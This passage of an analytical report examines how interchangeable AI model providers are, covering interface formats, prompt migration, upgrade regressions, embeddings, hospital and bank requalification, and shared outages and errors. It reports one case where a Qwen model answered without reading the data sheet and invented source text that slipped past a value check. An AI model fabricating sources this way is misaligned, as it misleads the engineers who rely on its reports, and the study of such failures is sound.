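**Tools that the developer runs** are the least interchangeable, because the work happens on the developer's computers. OpenAI offers web search, a search over files that the customer has uploaded, a tool that runs code and one that operates a computer screen. Customers can lose some of these tools without changing models. On 13 July 2026, OpenAI listed the features that were unavailable when customers used its models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. These included file search, computer use, the tool for running system commands, image generation and connections to remote MCP servers, although the models and the basic format were the same. Bedrock also limited GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to 272,000 tokens of context. A second host is therefore an incomplete second source for an application that depends on any of these features.

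### When a failed request looks like a success

Some of the best evidence on how interchangeable model interfaces are in practice comes from the chip industry. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026), two engineers at the chip maker Infineon, tested an agent that finds values in component data sheets, the kind of document that once defined what a second source had to deliver. They ran the same agent on several models through a LiteLLM gateway and recorded six failures.

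| Model and task | What went wrong | Did anything signal a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, whole PDF in one request | The gateway turned the PDF into a malformed image | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 as an agent | The gateway discarded the model's reasoning | No |
| Qwen, whole PDF in one request | The model's host could not read PDFs | Yes |
| Qwen as an agent | The enforced answer format blocked tool calls | No |
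| DeepSeek as an agent | The host lacked the markers for tool calls and rejected every request | Yes |
| Llama as an agent | The agent could not interpret the replies and ran out of turns | Yes |

The fourth failure is the most worrying. Ye and Lin had asked for answers in a fixed structure, a feature most developers offer. Anthropic's models applied the structure only to the final answer, so the agent could read the data sheet first. On the server that hosted Qwen, the same request field applied the structure to all output, so Qwen could not call tools. It answered every question without opening the data sheet and invented source text for each answer. The values were correct, so the check that compared them with the data sheet passed. The engineers found the problem only when one of them read the log of tool calls.

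They fixed it by delivering the answer through a tool call. Later, a change to the server that hosted Qwen caused another failure. When the agent offered a tool with a long description, about 3.7 kilobytes, the model repeated the beginning of a tool call until it reached its output limit. It handled short descriptions correctly. Each failed call still returned HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, so software that switches to a backup only when it receives an error code would have kept using the broken model.

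Ye and Lin conclude that "A uniform wire format silently distorts the models it was not designed for". They settled on Anthropic's format for Claude and Qwen and OpenAI's Responses for GPT-5.1. Their conclusion is a serious objection to a mandate, but their results support it only in part. Two of the six failures affected GPT-5.1. The gateway had translated badly, and switching to the native format fixed both. If OpenAI had been required to accept the shared format itself, it would have had the knowledge and incentive to avoid those errors. The other four came from how particular servers handled open-weight models, and a rule about message structure would not have fixed them. All six occurred on one company's gateway at one time, so they do not show how common such failures are.

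Two services can accept the same field and do different things with it, which is a harder problem for a mandate. A useful standard would have to specify what happens when a customer combines an enforced answer format with tools, and someone would have to test that combination. The six Open Responses tests that LLM-Rosetta passed cover text, streaming, tool use, longer conversations, images and structured answers. If each test checks one feature at a time, as their number suggests, a service with the Qwen fault could have passed all six.

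With these problems fixed, the agent got all 25 values right in three separate runs on each of the two leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. For this narrow job, the two developers' models could replace each other once engineers had found the right way to connect to each.

### Coding agents built around one developer

Barbaste and colleagues found that three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are each tied to their maker's own interface. Claude Code relies on Anthropic's caching, reasoning and tool-call format. Codex depends on OpenAI's Responses format and downloads instructions written for each OpenAI model from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can adjust the agent for a new model without customers installing anything.

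Model developers build agents for their own models, but many of the other agents in the study work with models from several companies. Three use LiteLLM, which gives them access to more than 100 models, but they use only some of each developer's special features. Three others have more carefully written or assembled connections and use nearly all the features that the developers' own agents use. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that these features are available to anyone willing to add the extra code.

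That code can be substantial. Pi, one of the independent agents, uses nine versions of the wire protocol to reach 35 providers and has about 20 settings for the quirks of individual models. Ten of those settings deal only with the different ways that supposedly OpenAI-compatible services represent reasoning. A shared standard with proper tests could make some of this code unnecessary.

Pi also gets around a commercial restriction by identifying itself to Anthropic as Claude Code when a user signs in with a Claude subscription, so that it can use the subscription's allowance. A programmer can copy an interface, but the company behind it still decides which software may use a cheap subscription, and a rule about message formats would not change that.

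The market has also begun to make it easier to switch between the agents themselves. Codex can import a user's sessions and settings from Claude Code, and another agent, OpenHands, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably. OpenAI has a strong incentive to make it easy to leave Anthropic, and this kind of self-interest may do more for customers than a standard would. But it gives no company a reason to make it easier for its own customers to leave.

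### What the market has left undone

Message formats are already mostly interchangeable without a mandate. Free software can translate the common parts of a request in less time than a network delay, and a gateway can do it for customers without engineers. Requiring every developer to accept one format would add some convenience and remove a layer of software that can introduce errors. A mandate could do more good by regulating how developers handle features they don't support. Requiring them to return an error instead of ignoring an unsupported setting would make a hurried switch much safer and have little effect on innovation. A minimum notice period before a developer stops supporting tool calls in an older format would do the same.

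Developers' model interfaces already share a core set of features: text, images, streaming, enforced answer formats and tools that the customer runs. Whether a customer can move anything else depends largely on where it is hosted. A hospital that keeps its own documents, conversation history and tools can take them to another developer, while one that has uploaded its documents to a developer's file search must build a replacement for that service. A mandate could cover the second hospital only by applying to hosted services as well as messages, and developers compete hardest on those services and change them fastest.

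## If the interface stays the same, how much does behaviour change?

A hospital that switches its software to another developer's model still has to check whether the new model does the job as well as the old one. In the Intel–AMD dispute, a court could settle this kind of question with a data sheet, because Intel's engineers had designed the chip to do what the sheet listed. Language model developers have no such list and discover much of what a model does by testing it after training.

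Customers know even less than the developer. OpenAI described GPT-3 and GPT-4 in long research reports, but has described later models mostly in product pages, release notes and safety documents. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, newer models are used in more products, while OpenAI publishes less technical detail about them.

The models also change often. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, counted five major releases from OpenAI in the first half of 2025. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report that their employer, the software company Verint, has had to replace retiring models roughly every 12 months.

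### Taking a prompt to another model

Tripathi and colleagues work at Tursio, which sells a search tool that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. They built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and refined their prompts until the model passed all their tests. When OpenAI retired that model, they ran the same prompts and tests on two newer OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

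GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor and no longer filled in what the prompts left out. For example, if a question asked how something had changed "over time", it might not sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned answers in a format that Tursio's software could not read. The engineers added explicit rules and examples to the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. Their first migration took a couple of months. Once they had a set of 110 representative questions and a routine for fixing the prompts that failed, a migration took a couple of weeks.

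The fall from 100% to 98% is partly because Tursio's engineers had written the prompts around the old model, so almost any other model would have done worse at first. But small losses can add up, because Tursio makes 33 model calls on average to answer one question. If a new model introduced a 1% chance of error in each call, and any error spoiled the answer, about 28% of questions would fail (1 − 0.99³³). Tursio's tests don't measure this, so the figure only illustrates how quickly errors can compound across many calls.

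In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well prompts for programming problems carry over between models. They wrote prompts for GPT-4o, ran them unchanged on other models, and then used GPT-5 to adapt them. The method compares pairs of prompts that suit the old and new models, describes how they differ, and applies the same changes to a new prompt. The test problems included basic ones from HumanEval and MBPP and much harder ones from CodeContests.

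| Model and prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 91.1% | 79.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original prompt | 68.7% | 65.6% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adapted prompt | 79.9% | 73.6% | 23.8% |
| o3, original prompt | 92.3% | 77.9% | 48.6% |
| o3, adapted prompt | 97.2% | 80.4% | 56.4% |

Wang and colleagues call the performance gap between a reused prompt and the best prompt for the new model "model drifting". A customer replacing GPT-4o probably cares more about whether the new model does worse than GPT-4o did. By that measure, moving to o3 with the old prompt did almost no harm on the basic problems and greatly improved results on the hard ones. Moving to Llama lowered the HumanEval score by 22 points, and adapting the prompt recovered only half of the loss. A customer who skips adaptation loses less when the replacement is stronger, but still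 misses some of the possible improvement.

Automatic rewriting can also make prompts worse. Another tool, GEPA, produced a prompt that cut Llama's HumanEval score from 68.7% to 36.0%. A customer that let software rewrite its prompts during an outage, without testing the results, could easily do worse than if it had kept the originals.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an experiment with eleven models and 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Standing instructions tuned for one model lowered another model's accuracy by 1.4% on average, so they seldom helped but usually did little harm.

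Verint's experience is more useful because it involved a working product and several vendors. Its question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for staff in customer-support centres. When Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement, Casey and colleagues tested eleven replacements from five developers, including Anthropic. They first removed models that could not return answers in the required XML format, then compared the rest on correctness, refusals, speed and style. They chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B for most of the work, estimating that it answered Verint's own test questions correctly about 10 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku. They also tried rewriting the prompt for another finalist, by hand and with two automatic tools, but found no version that was clearly better than the original, which had carried over "surprisingly well".

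Verint was replacing a small, old model, so it was probably easy to find one that gave better answers. The task was also forgiving, because the model only had to answer from documents it was given. The format was harder to carry over. Two open-weight models from OpenAI failed because they could not follow the XML format consistently, and Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the engineers added examples to the prompt. A clinic with a similar task could probably reuse most of its prompt with another good model, but it would likely have trouble wherever its software needs an exact format.

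### How a better average can hide new errors

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 test cases with known answers. The old model gets 900 right and the new one gets 920 right, so the new one looks safer. The table shows one way these scores could arise.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

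The new model fixed 70 of the old model's errors but made 50 new ones, so more than half of its 80 errors are on cases the old model got right.

The average understates the harm from these new errors if staff have adapted to the old model. Suppose the nurses know which kinds of case the old model gets wrong and check all of those by hand, so they catch all 100 of its errors. The same checks catch only 30 of the new model's errors, and the other 50 reach patients, even though the new model is two points more accurate. Staff can learn the new model's weak spots too, but they would need time to find them before they could adjust their checks.

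Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how answers changed across three OpenAI models. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name. They counted a question as improved or worsened only if the share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. The table gives their results for the two consecutive upgrades.

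| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions improved | Questions worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
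| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade, including those that raised the average, made the model reliably worse on some questions. The hospital example, in which 5% of cases got worse, is therefore realistic for questions of this difficulty. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither trivial nor impossible for the models, so performance on a typical business task would probably change less.

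Much of the decline was again in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions when the scoring required exact compliance, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored differences such as stray formatting. A human reader might not notice the change, but it could break a program that reads the answers.

A buyer who tests each question once will miss most real regressions and spend time on false alarms. Xu and Wu picked one answer at random from each model for every question. Across all their comparisons, performance on a question had reliably worsened in 202 cases, but a right answer turned into a wrong one in only 87 of them. Another 88 right-to-wrong changes occurred on questions where performance had not reliably worsened.

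The GPT results come from one vendor. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied agents moving between developers. They gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. They then tested the models in scenarios from 12 regulated fields, such as a manager pressing the agent to skip a required step.

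When asked beforehand, every model committed strongly to following the rules. Under pressure, Google's Gemma followed them in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek's model in 94.5% and Z.ai's GLM in 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM more than doubled the violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%, though the difference between GLM and DeepSeek was too small to distinguish them. The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points and barely changed the other two. A company that developed its instructions on Gemma might reasonably believe they kept the agent compliant, then lose that protection when it changed models.

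These differences are small, the one between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant, and the scenarios were multiple-choice. But the result is a good reason to test how a replacement model behaves, since asking models about their intentions revealed nothing.

### What has no standard form to carry across

Prompts at least belong to the customer and are plain text. Some customers also depend on things that only work with a particular model.

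Fine-tuned versions are the clearest case of behaviour changing even when the interface stays the same. Fine-tuning trains a model further on the customer's own examples to teach it a house style or a specialised task. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the resulting parameters, and no other company can run them. The customer can usually reuse its examples to train another model, but it must pay for the training and test the result as a new model.

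*When the Model Retires* gives a rough idea of the extra work in code, based on changes that open-source projects on GitHub made after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. The median number of lines added was 6 for applications that relied only on prompts, 63 for those whose agents called tools, 155 for those that searched stored documents, and 693 for those with fine-tuned models. Only 62 projects had fine-tuned models, and lines of code are a poor measure of the training and testing involved, but the ranking is plausible.

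**Stored embeddings** create a different problem because they work only with the model that computed them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. A hospital can compute one for each page of its guidelines and store them in an index. When a clinician asks a question, the software computes an embedding of the question and finds the pages with similar numbers. If a different model computes the question's embedding, the comparison fails, because each model has its own way of turning meaning into numbers.

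Researchers disagree about whether a customer can avoid recomputing the index. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposed an adapter, a small program that translates the new model's numbers into the old model's. It recovered 95–99% of the search quality of a complete rebuild. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, point out that an adapter should instead be compared with the old model, which the customer already has. In one typical upgrade, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant passages and the new one 88.1%, so an adapter would have to keep 94.7% of the new model's quality just to match the old one. The best of the five kinds they tried kept 64%. Across the other model pairs they tested with adapters, an adapter beat the old model for only one pair, two sizes of the same developer's model, and the margin was negligible.

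Zhao and colleagues assume that the old model stays available while the customer rebuilds its index. Under that assumption, their advice to recompute everything is sound, and the customer loses little in the meantime. After a sudden cut-off, the old model can no longer embed new questions, so the index is useless until the customer has recomputed it. A poor search through an adapter might then be better than none for a day or two. The customer could build the adapter even after the cut-off, because it still has the old embeddings of its documents and can compute new ones for a sample of them.

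Customers may be tempted to save time by mixing old and new embeddings in the same index. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) found that recomputing half of an index raised accuracy by only 5.0 points, compared with 11.9 for a full rebuild. The software gave no error, because both models produced embeddings of the same length.

Hospitals can largely avoid the problem by running an open-weight embedding model on their own computers. Nobody can withdraw it, and it doesn't have to come from the company that supplies the main model. An interface mandate would not help much here, because a common format for requesting embeddings does not make two models' embeddings comparable.

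**Accumulated memory** is harder to protect. Agents that work for weeks keep records of what they have done, and a replacement has to make sense of them. Goyal and Ray tested four ways of storing the same history, using versions of Llama and Qwen as the old and new models. With free-form notes, Llama's accuracy rose by 9.9 points when it used Qwen's notes instead of its own, and Qwen's fell by 13.3 points when it used Llama's, probably because Qwen took better notes. In an early check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed for the questions, against 65% for Llama's. When the models filled in a fixed set of fields instead, it made almost no difference which model had written the record.

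Goyal and Ray also tried to repair bad notes. Rewriting the notes without the original history never restored 90% of the new model's normal performance in 48 attempts. Rewriting them with the original history did so in 34 of 48 attempts when switching in one direction. They used two small models and artificial histories, so real losses could be quite different. Still, a customer can easily keep a full record of its agent's work and have a new model write its own notes from it.

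Even with a full record of the earlier work, a new model may not behave as it normally would. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on linked tasks, such as a series of purchases, and changed the model partway through. The new model tended to copy the old one's habits. A weak model that inherited a stronger model's history wrote more detailed searches and bought the right item more often. A strong model that inherited a weaker model's history checked its work less and performed worse than if it had done all the work itself. Summarising the weak model's history before the handover reduced this loss but did not remove it. An emergency backup is often weaker than the model it replaces, so it might benefit from the old history, and the greater concern for the customer is handing the work back to the stronger model afterwards.

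### Requalification in hospitals and banks

Unlike the Pentagon, a hospital that uses an AI medical device cannot approve its own software and depends on the manufacturer and the regulator. A bank mostly approves its own software, with oversight from a supervisor.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat patients, although a 2016 law exempts some tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. If a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, it normally has to file a new submission before selling the changed version, and replacing the model that produces the device's answers would very probably count. The manufacturer would have to retest accuracy on clinical data, redo its risk analysis, and show that the new version still suits its stated purpose. For the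 most common kind of submission, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of its own review time, whereas Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks.

Manufacturers can do some of this in advance. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. These plans suit companies that retrain their own models, but a manufacturer might also be able to name a specific backup model and the tests it must pass. A plan that allowed any model with a compatible interface would be much harder to approve, because it would not really describe the change.

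Bank rules date from a time when a "model" usually meant a formula for credit losses or market risk, and supervisors have not always been clear about which uses of language models the rules cover. American supervisors set the pattern in 2011, when they told banks to have independent staff examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its results with what happened. Banks had to validate material changes, and supervisors recommended running the original and adjusted models side by side. They applied the same principles to vendors' products, even when the vendor kept the details secret. They also told banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable, which is close to asking for a second source.

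The Bank of England's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, similarly require each bank to check that a vendor's model meets the bank's own standards, and to validate its use of the model with its own results. A bank can generally approve a replacement without waiting for a regulator if the model is not used to set the bank's capital requirements, so it could validate a second model before needing it.

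Sudden interruptions are a problem in both fields because the old model is no longer available to run alongside the new one. A bank could still compare the two models' answers, but only if it had saved the old model's answers and not just its prompts.

### Can acceptance tests take the place of a specification?

Supporters of second-sourcing have a good reply. AMD's chip only had to do what the data sheet listed, and an AI buyer could similarly define what it needs with an acceptance test, a set of cases with agreed answers and a pass mark for each kind of case. Any model that passed would count as a replacement, even if it behaved differently in other ways. Tursio and Verint both did roughly this and ended up with working products.

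Passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a chip. If a chip works at 4.5 volts and at 5.5 volts, an engineer can reasonably expect it to work at 5. A model that answers two questions correctly can fail on a third that looks very similar. Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks argue in *AI Assurance* (2026) that tests of AI systems can therefore reduce risk but never prove correctness. They add that the same test on the same system can give different scores on different days.

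Rare errors are particularly hard to detect. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 5 of every 1,000 cases. A test of 100 random cases has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of including no such mistakes. The hospital would need about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can do better by adding dangerous cases to the test, but only if it already knows which cases are dangerous.

Someone also has to mark the answers. Verint compared five automatic ways of doing this with human judgement. On the company's own questions, the best one accepted an estimated 38% of the answers that people had marked wrong. Casey and colleagues sensibly measured each marker's error rate and widened the margins of error on their estimates to match, but they still needed people to judge a sample of answers. In medicine, those people would be doctors, whose time is expensive.

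Supporters also argue that customers already do this work at every upgrade, so testing a rival model adds little. Results on regressions support them. Xu and Wu found reliable changes in 12–24% of questions when customers stayed with OpenAI, so customers need to test even if they keep the same vendor. Verint directly compared upgrading with switching, using its own questions. Anthropic's newer Claude 4.5 Haiku gave correct answers about 13 points more often than the old model, and Qwen3-32B about 10 points more often, but there were too few questions to distinguish the two results. Qwen3-32B needed a little extra work on the format and was cheaper.

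Most customers do not seem to be this careful. *When the Model Retires* estimates that 82% of genuine migrations in open-source projects came after the old model's shutdown date, with the median change 39 days after it. Some of these projects were probably not in active use, and coders classed only 40% of the late migrations as repairs to something broken. That means roughly a third of all migrations were visible repairs. Some failures went unnoticed because the software hid them. For example, one app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was shut down.

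Few of these projects seem to have tested the replacement. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mention an evaluation or regression tests, though some developers may have tested without saying so. Only 8% of the projects that named their new model moved to another provider, and another 16% added a second one. Projects that already sent requests through a gateway or similar layer were about as likely to be late as the others (70% against 72%). They also added more lines of code (20 against 8), perhaps because they were larger. This is discouraging for a mandate, since a gateway provides much of what a common interface would.

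Many open-source projects on GitHub are hobby projects, and a bank with a validation team would surely do better. The length of notice also made a large difference. About 13% of migrations were late when OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, compared with 86–98% for three Claude models that Anthropic retired with 60 to 76 days' notice. Moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan, but the pattern held across other retirements. Longer notice might therefore help ordinary customers more than a common interface would, although it cannot help with an outage or a government order.

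The last part of the reply is that AI tools are making the rework quick, and the evidence for this is strong for one kind of task. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers work at Amazon, where models extract details such as a shirt's colour from product listings. Engineers needed about 60 person-days to adapt the prompts to a new model by hand. With an automatic system that kept the task definitions and rewrote only the structure and format, they needed two days of human oversight, and the whole process took one to six days. On one smaller model, the automatic prompt scored 76.5 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, against 76.6 for the human one and 75.1 for the old prompt reused unchanged. Stronger models lost less from reuse.

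The 60-day figure is the same for every model, so it is probably a rough estimate, but the saving would be big even if the estimate were far off. Amazon could test against 128,000 product listings with known answers, an advantage many critical users lack. The automatic system could try dozens of prompts because it could score each one. A hospital without such a collection would have to build one first, and AI tools help less with deciding the right answers than with rewriting prompts.

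An acceptance test can therefore replace most of a specification for tasks with checkable answers and frequent errors, such as reading product listings or answering from a manual. It is much weaker for rare, serious errors of judgement, which matter most in a critical deployment. The time a migration takes also limits the test's use in an emergency. Even Amazon's fastest migration took a day, and it needed no regulator's permission. A hospital that had already tested a second model could switch to it in minutes, provided the manufacturer had also cleared that model with the FDA.

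## Would two models fail independently?

A hospital that has tested two models and can switch between them in minutes still depends on the backup working when the main model doesn't. The backup might be down at the same time, or it might answer and make the same mistake. Shared outages and shared mistakes have different causes and call for different evidence, so this section covers them separately.

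### How a shared cause spoils a backup

A common-cause failure is one event that disables a main system and its backup together. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 53 minutes. If instead a tenth of each provider's outages have a cause that hits both, those shared outages last 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours. The remaining outages still overlap by chance for another 43 minutes, so a hospital that uses both providers has no model for about nine and a half hours a year.

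| Arrangement | Hours a year with no model |
|---|---|
| One provider | 87.6 |
| Two providers, independent outages | 0.9 |
| Two providers, a tenth of outages shared | 9.5 |
| Three providers, a tenth of outages shared by all | 8.8 |
| Two providers, a twentieth of outages shared | 5.2 |

Even with shared outages, a second provider is clearly worth having because it removes 78 of the 88 hours of downtime. A third adds almost nothing if the same events disable all three. Halving the shared downtime would remove more than four hours, so a buyer with two providers should find out what those providers have in common before paying for a third.

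Outages can also coincide when providers share no components, because providers are busy at the same times. Two independent providers that are each down 1% of the time would be down together for 0.9 hours a year if their outages were spread evenly. If all their outages fell in the busiest quarter of the week, when traffic is heavy and engineers are making changes, each would be down for 4% of those hours, and they would be down together for 3.5 hours a year.

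### The outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the same Thursday morning. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic began investigating at 13:26 UTC and that the incident ended at 16:23. It affected seven Claude models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1. Grok went down at about 13:30, according to *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026), and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that its outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from 14:43 to 15:17, and that OpenAI later recorded another period of errors.

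Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The companies have not confirmed a common cause, but there is a plausible one for two of them. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI and the maker of Grok, blamed its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic was one of its tenants, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus 1 data centre, which is also in Memphis. Anthropic attributed its outage to an "infrastructure issue" and did not name a provider.

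The timing makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. If each had 50 outages a year at random times, one of Claude's would start within four minutes of one of Grok's about once in 26 years. The figure of 50 is a guess, and status pages record when a company noticed a problem rather than when it began, but the estimate would have to be far off for such close timing to be common. OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to the other two because it started more than an hour later and the company gave a specific cause of its own. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were coincidental or came from an unseen shared dependency, which seems right for the three together.

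The choice of backup mattered a great deal that morning. Customers who used Claude with Grok in reserve could use neither for about two and three-quarter hours. Those with OpenAI in reserve probably did much better. The reported errors mainly concerned ChatGPT and Codex, so software that called OpenAI's models directly may have kept working for at least most of the morning. This is uncertain because Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the status notice from Duke University's IT office, also listed other applications that rely on OpenAI models, and the office did not confirm a full recovery until 18:33 UTC. Some users also complained about Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage.

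A hospital could hardly have seen the risk by reading its contracts, because the connection between Anthropic and SpaceXAI was a lease on a building. The two companies are rivals with separate models, interfaces and sales teams.

### What rival developers share

**Data centres and clouds** are the most obvious layer that two developers might share. Sharing them matters more because hardware seems to cause most failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers Microsoft's own services, found that infrastructure was the primary cause of incidents with language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents into infrastructure failures, wrong model settings, faults in the software that runs the model, and operational mistakes. Two developers would rarely share the last three, which come from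 one company's own software and staff. Many infrastructure faults are also local, such as a broken machine, so probably only a minority of outages could hit two developers at once.

**Network services** sit between users and the models. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which filters and routes traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent a faulty file across its network. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or many unrelated sites. The models were probably running normally, and software that reached them by another route, such as a cloud provider's private connection, would probably have kept working.

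**Chips** are a slower-acting shared cause of failure. Most frontier developers run their models on processors made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. If production there halted, existing models would keep running, but every developer would be short of the spare capacity that a backup needs when many customers switch to it at once.

When one provider fails, customers who switch can overload the others. When ChatGPT failed in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity told visitors it was over capacity, which Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* attributed to a surge in requests. Claude's website failed the same morning. During a ChatGPT outage in June 2026, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* reported more activity at Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Neither report gives figures for the extra traffic, so they are weak evidence of its size.

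Business spending is an imperfect measure of load, but it gives a rough idea of how big a surge could be. In Ramp's October figures, about 60% of tracked token spending went to Anthropic and 35% to OpenAI. If a fifth of Anthropic's demand moved to OpenAI within a few minutes, OpenAI's load from these firms would rise by about a third, and few companies keep that much spare capacity.

Badly written software for switching to a backup makes this worse. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several providers, describes retry storms that follow simple attempts at automatic switching. Suppose a healthy backup can handle 1,000 requests a second and suddenly gets 1,100 when customers switch to it. It rejects 100. If the customers' software resends each rejected request three times, the backup now gets 1,400 requests, rejects more, and receives still more repeats. Software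 can avoid this by waiting longer between attempts and giving up after a few, but this works only if every customer's software does it.

One **government order** could disable Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI together, because all four are American. The order that suspended Fable 5 covered only Anthropic's models, but other models could produce the demonstration that prompted it, so the same reasoning could have justified action against rivals. Buyers most worried about this need a backup from another country or an open-weight model on their own computers. Ramp's data suggest that few American firms have either.

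### When both models answer and both are wrong

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases. Their errors may overlap, however, and statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when one model's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same cases. If each model is wrong with probability *p*, both are wrong with probability

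*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5% of cases.

A hospital might run both models on every yes-or-no question and send disagreements to a doctor. If the models' errors were independent, the second model would expose 90 of every 100 mistakes the first one makes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would expose only 45, and the doctor would not see the other 55.

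Whether overlap in the two models' errors is bad depends on what the hospital wants the second model for. If the second model only stands in when the first is unavailable, overlap does little harm and may help, because staff already know which cases to double-check. In the earlier example of a hospital replacing its model, 50 new errors reached patients because nurses were watching for the old model's mistakes. The correlation between those two models' errors works out at about 0.27, and a higher correlation would have meant fewer new errors. But low overlap also makes two models better at checking each other, so a buyer cannot have a backup that is both an easy replacement and an excellent second opinion.

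Overlap does harm a standby in one case, when the hospital drops its main model because of a dangerous flaw and the backup has the same flaw. Overlap also matters to people outside the hospital. An applicant wrongly rejected by one bank's model can try another bank, but this helps only if the other bank's model makes different mistakes.

### How much do models' errors overlap?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, Helm. For each pair of models, the study measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, where each question had three wrong options, pairs matched 60% of the time on average, against a third for random choices. On the Hugging Face questions,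 most of which had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random choices.

Buying from different companies gave less protection than one might expect. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. But if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, where Kim and colleagues also accounted for the models' architecture and size, sharing a company mattered slightly more than accuracy. The Helm result is discouraging for critical users, who will usually want the most accurate models for both roles.

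Two companies can also sell what looks like nearly the same product. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. On those questions, a customer who bought one as a backup for the other would nearly always have gotten the same wrong answer from both.

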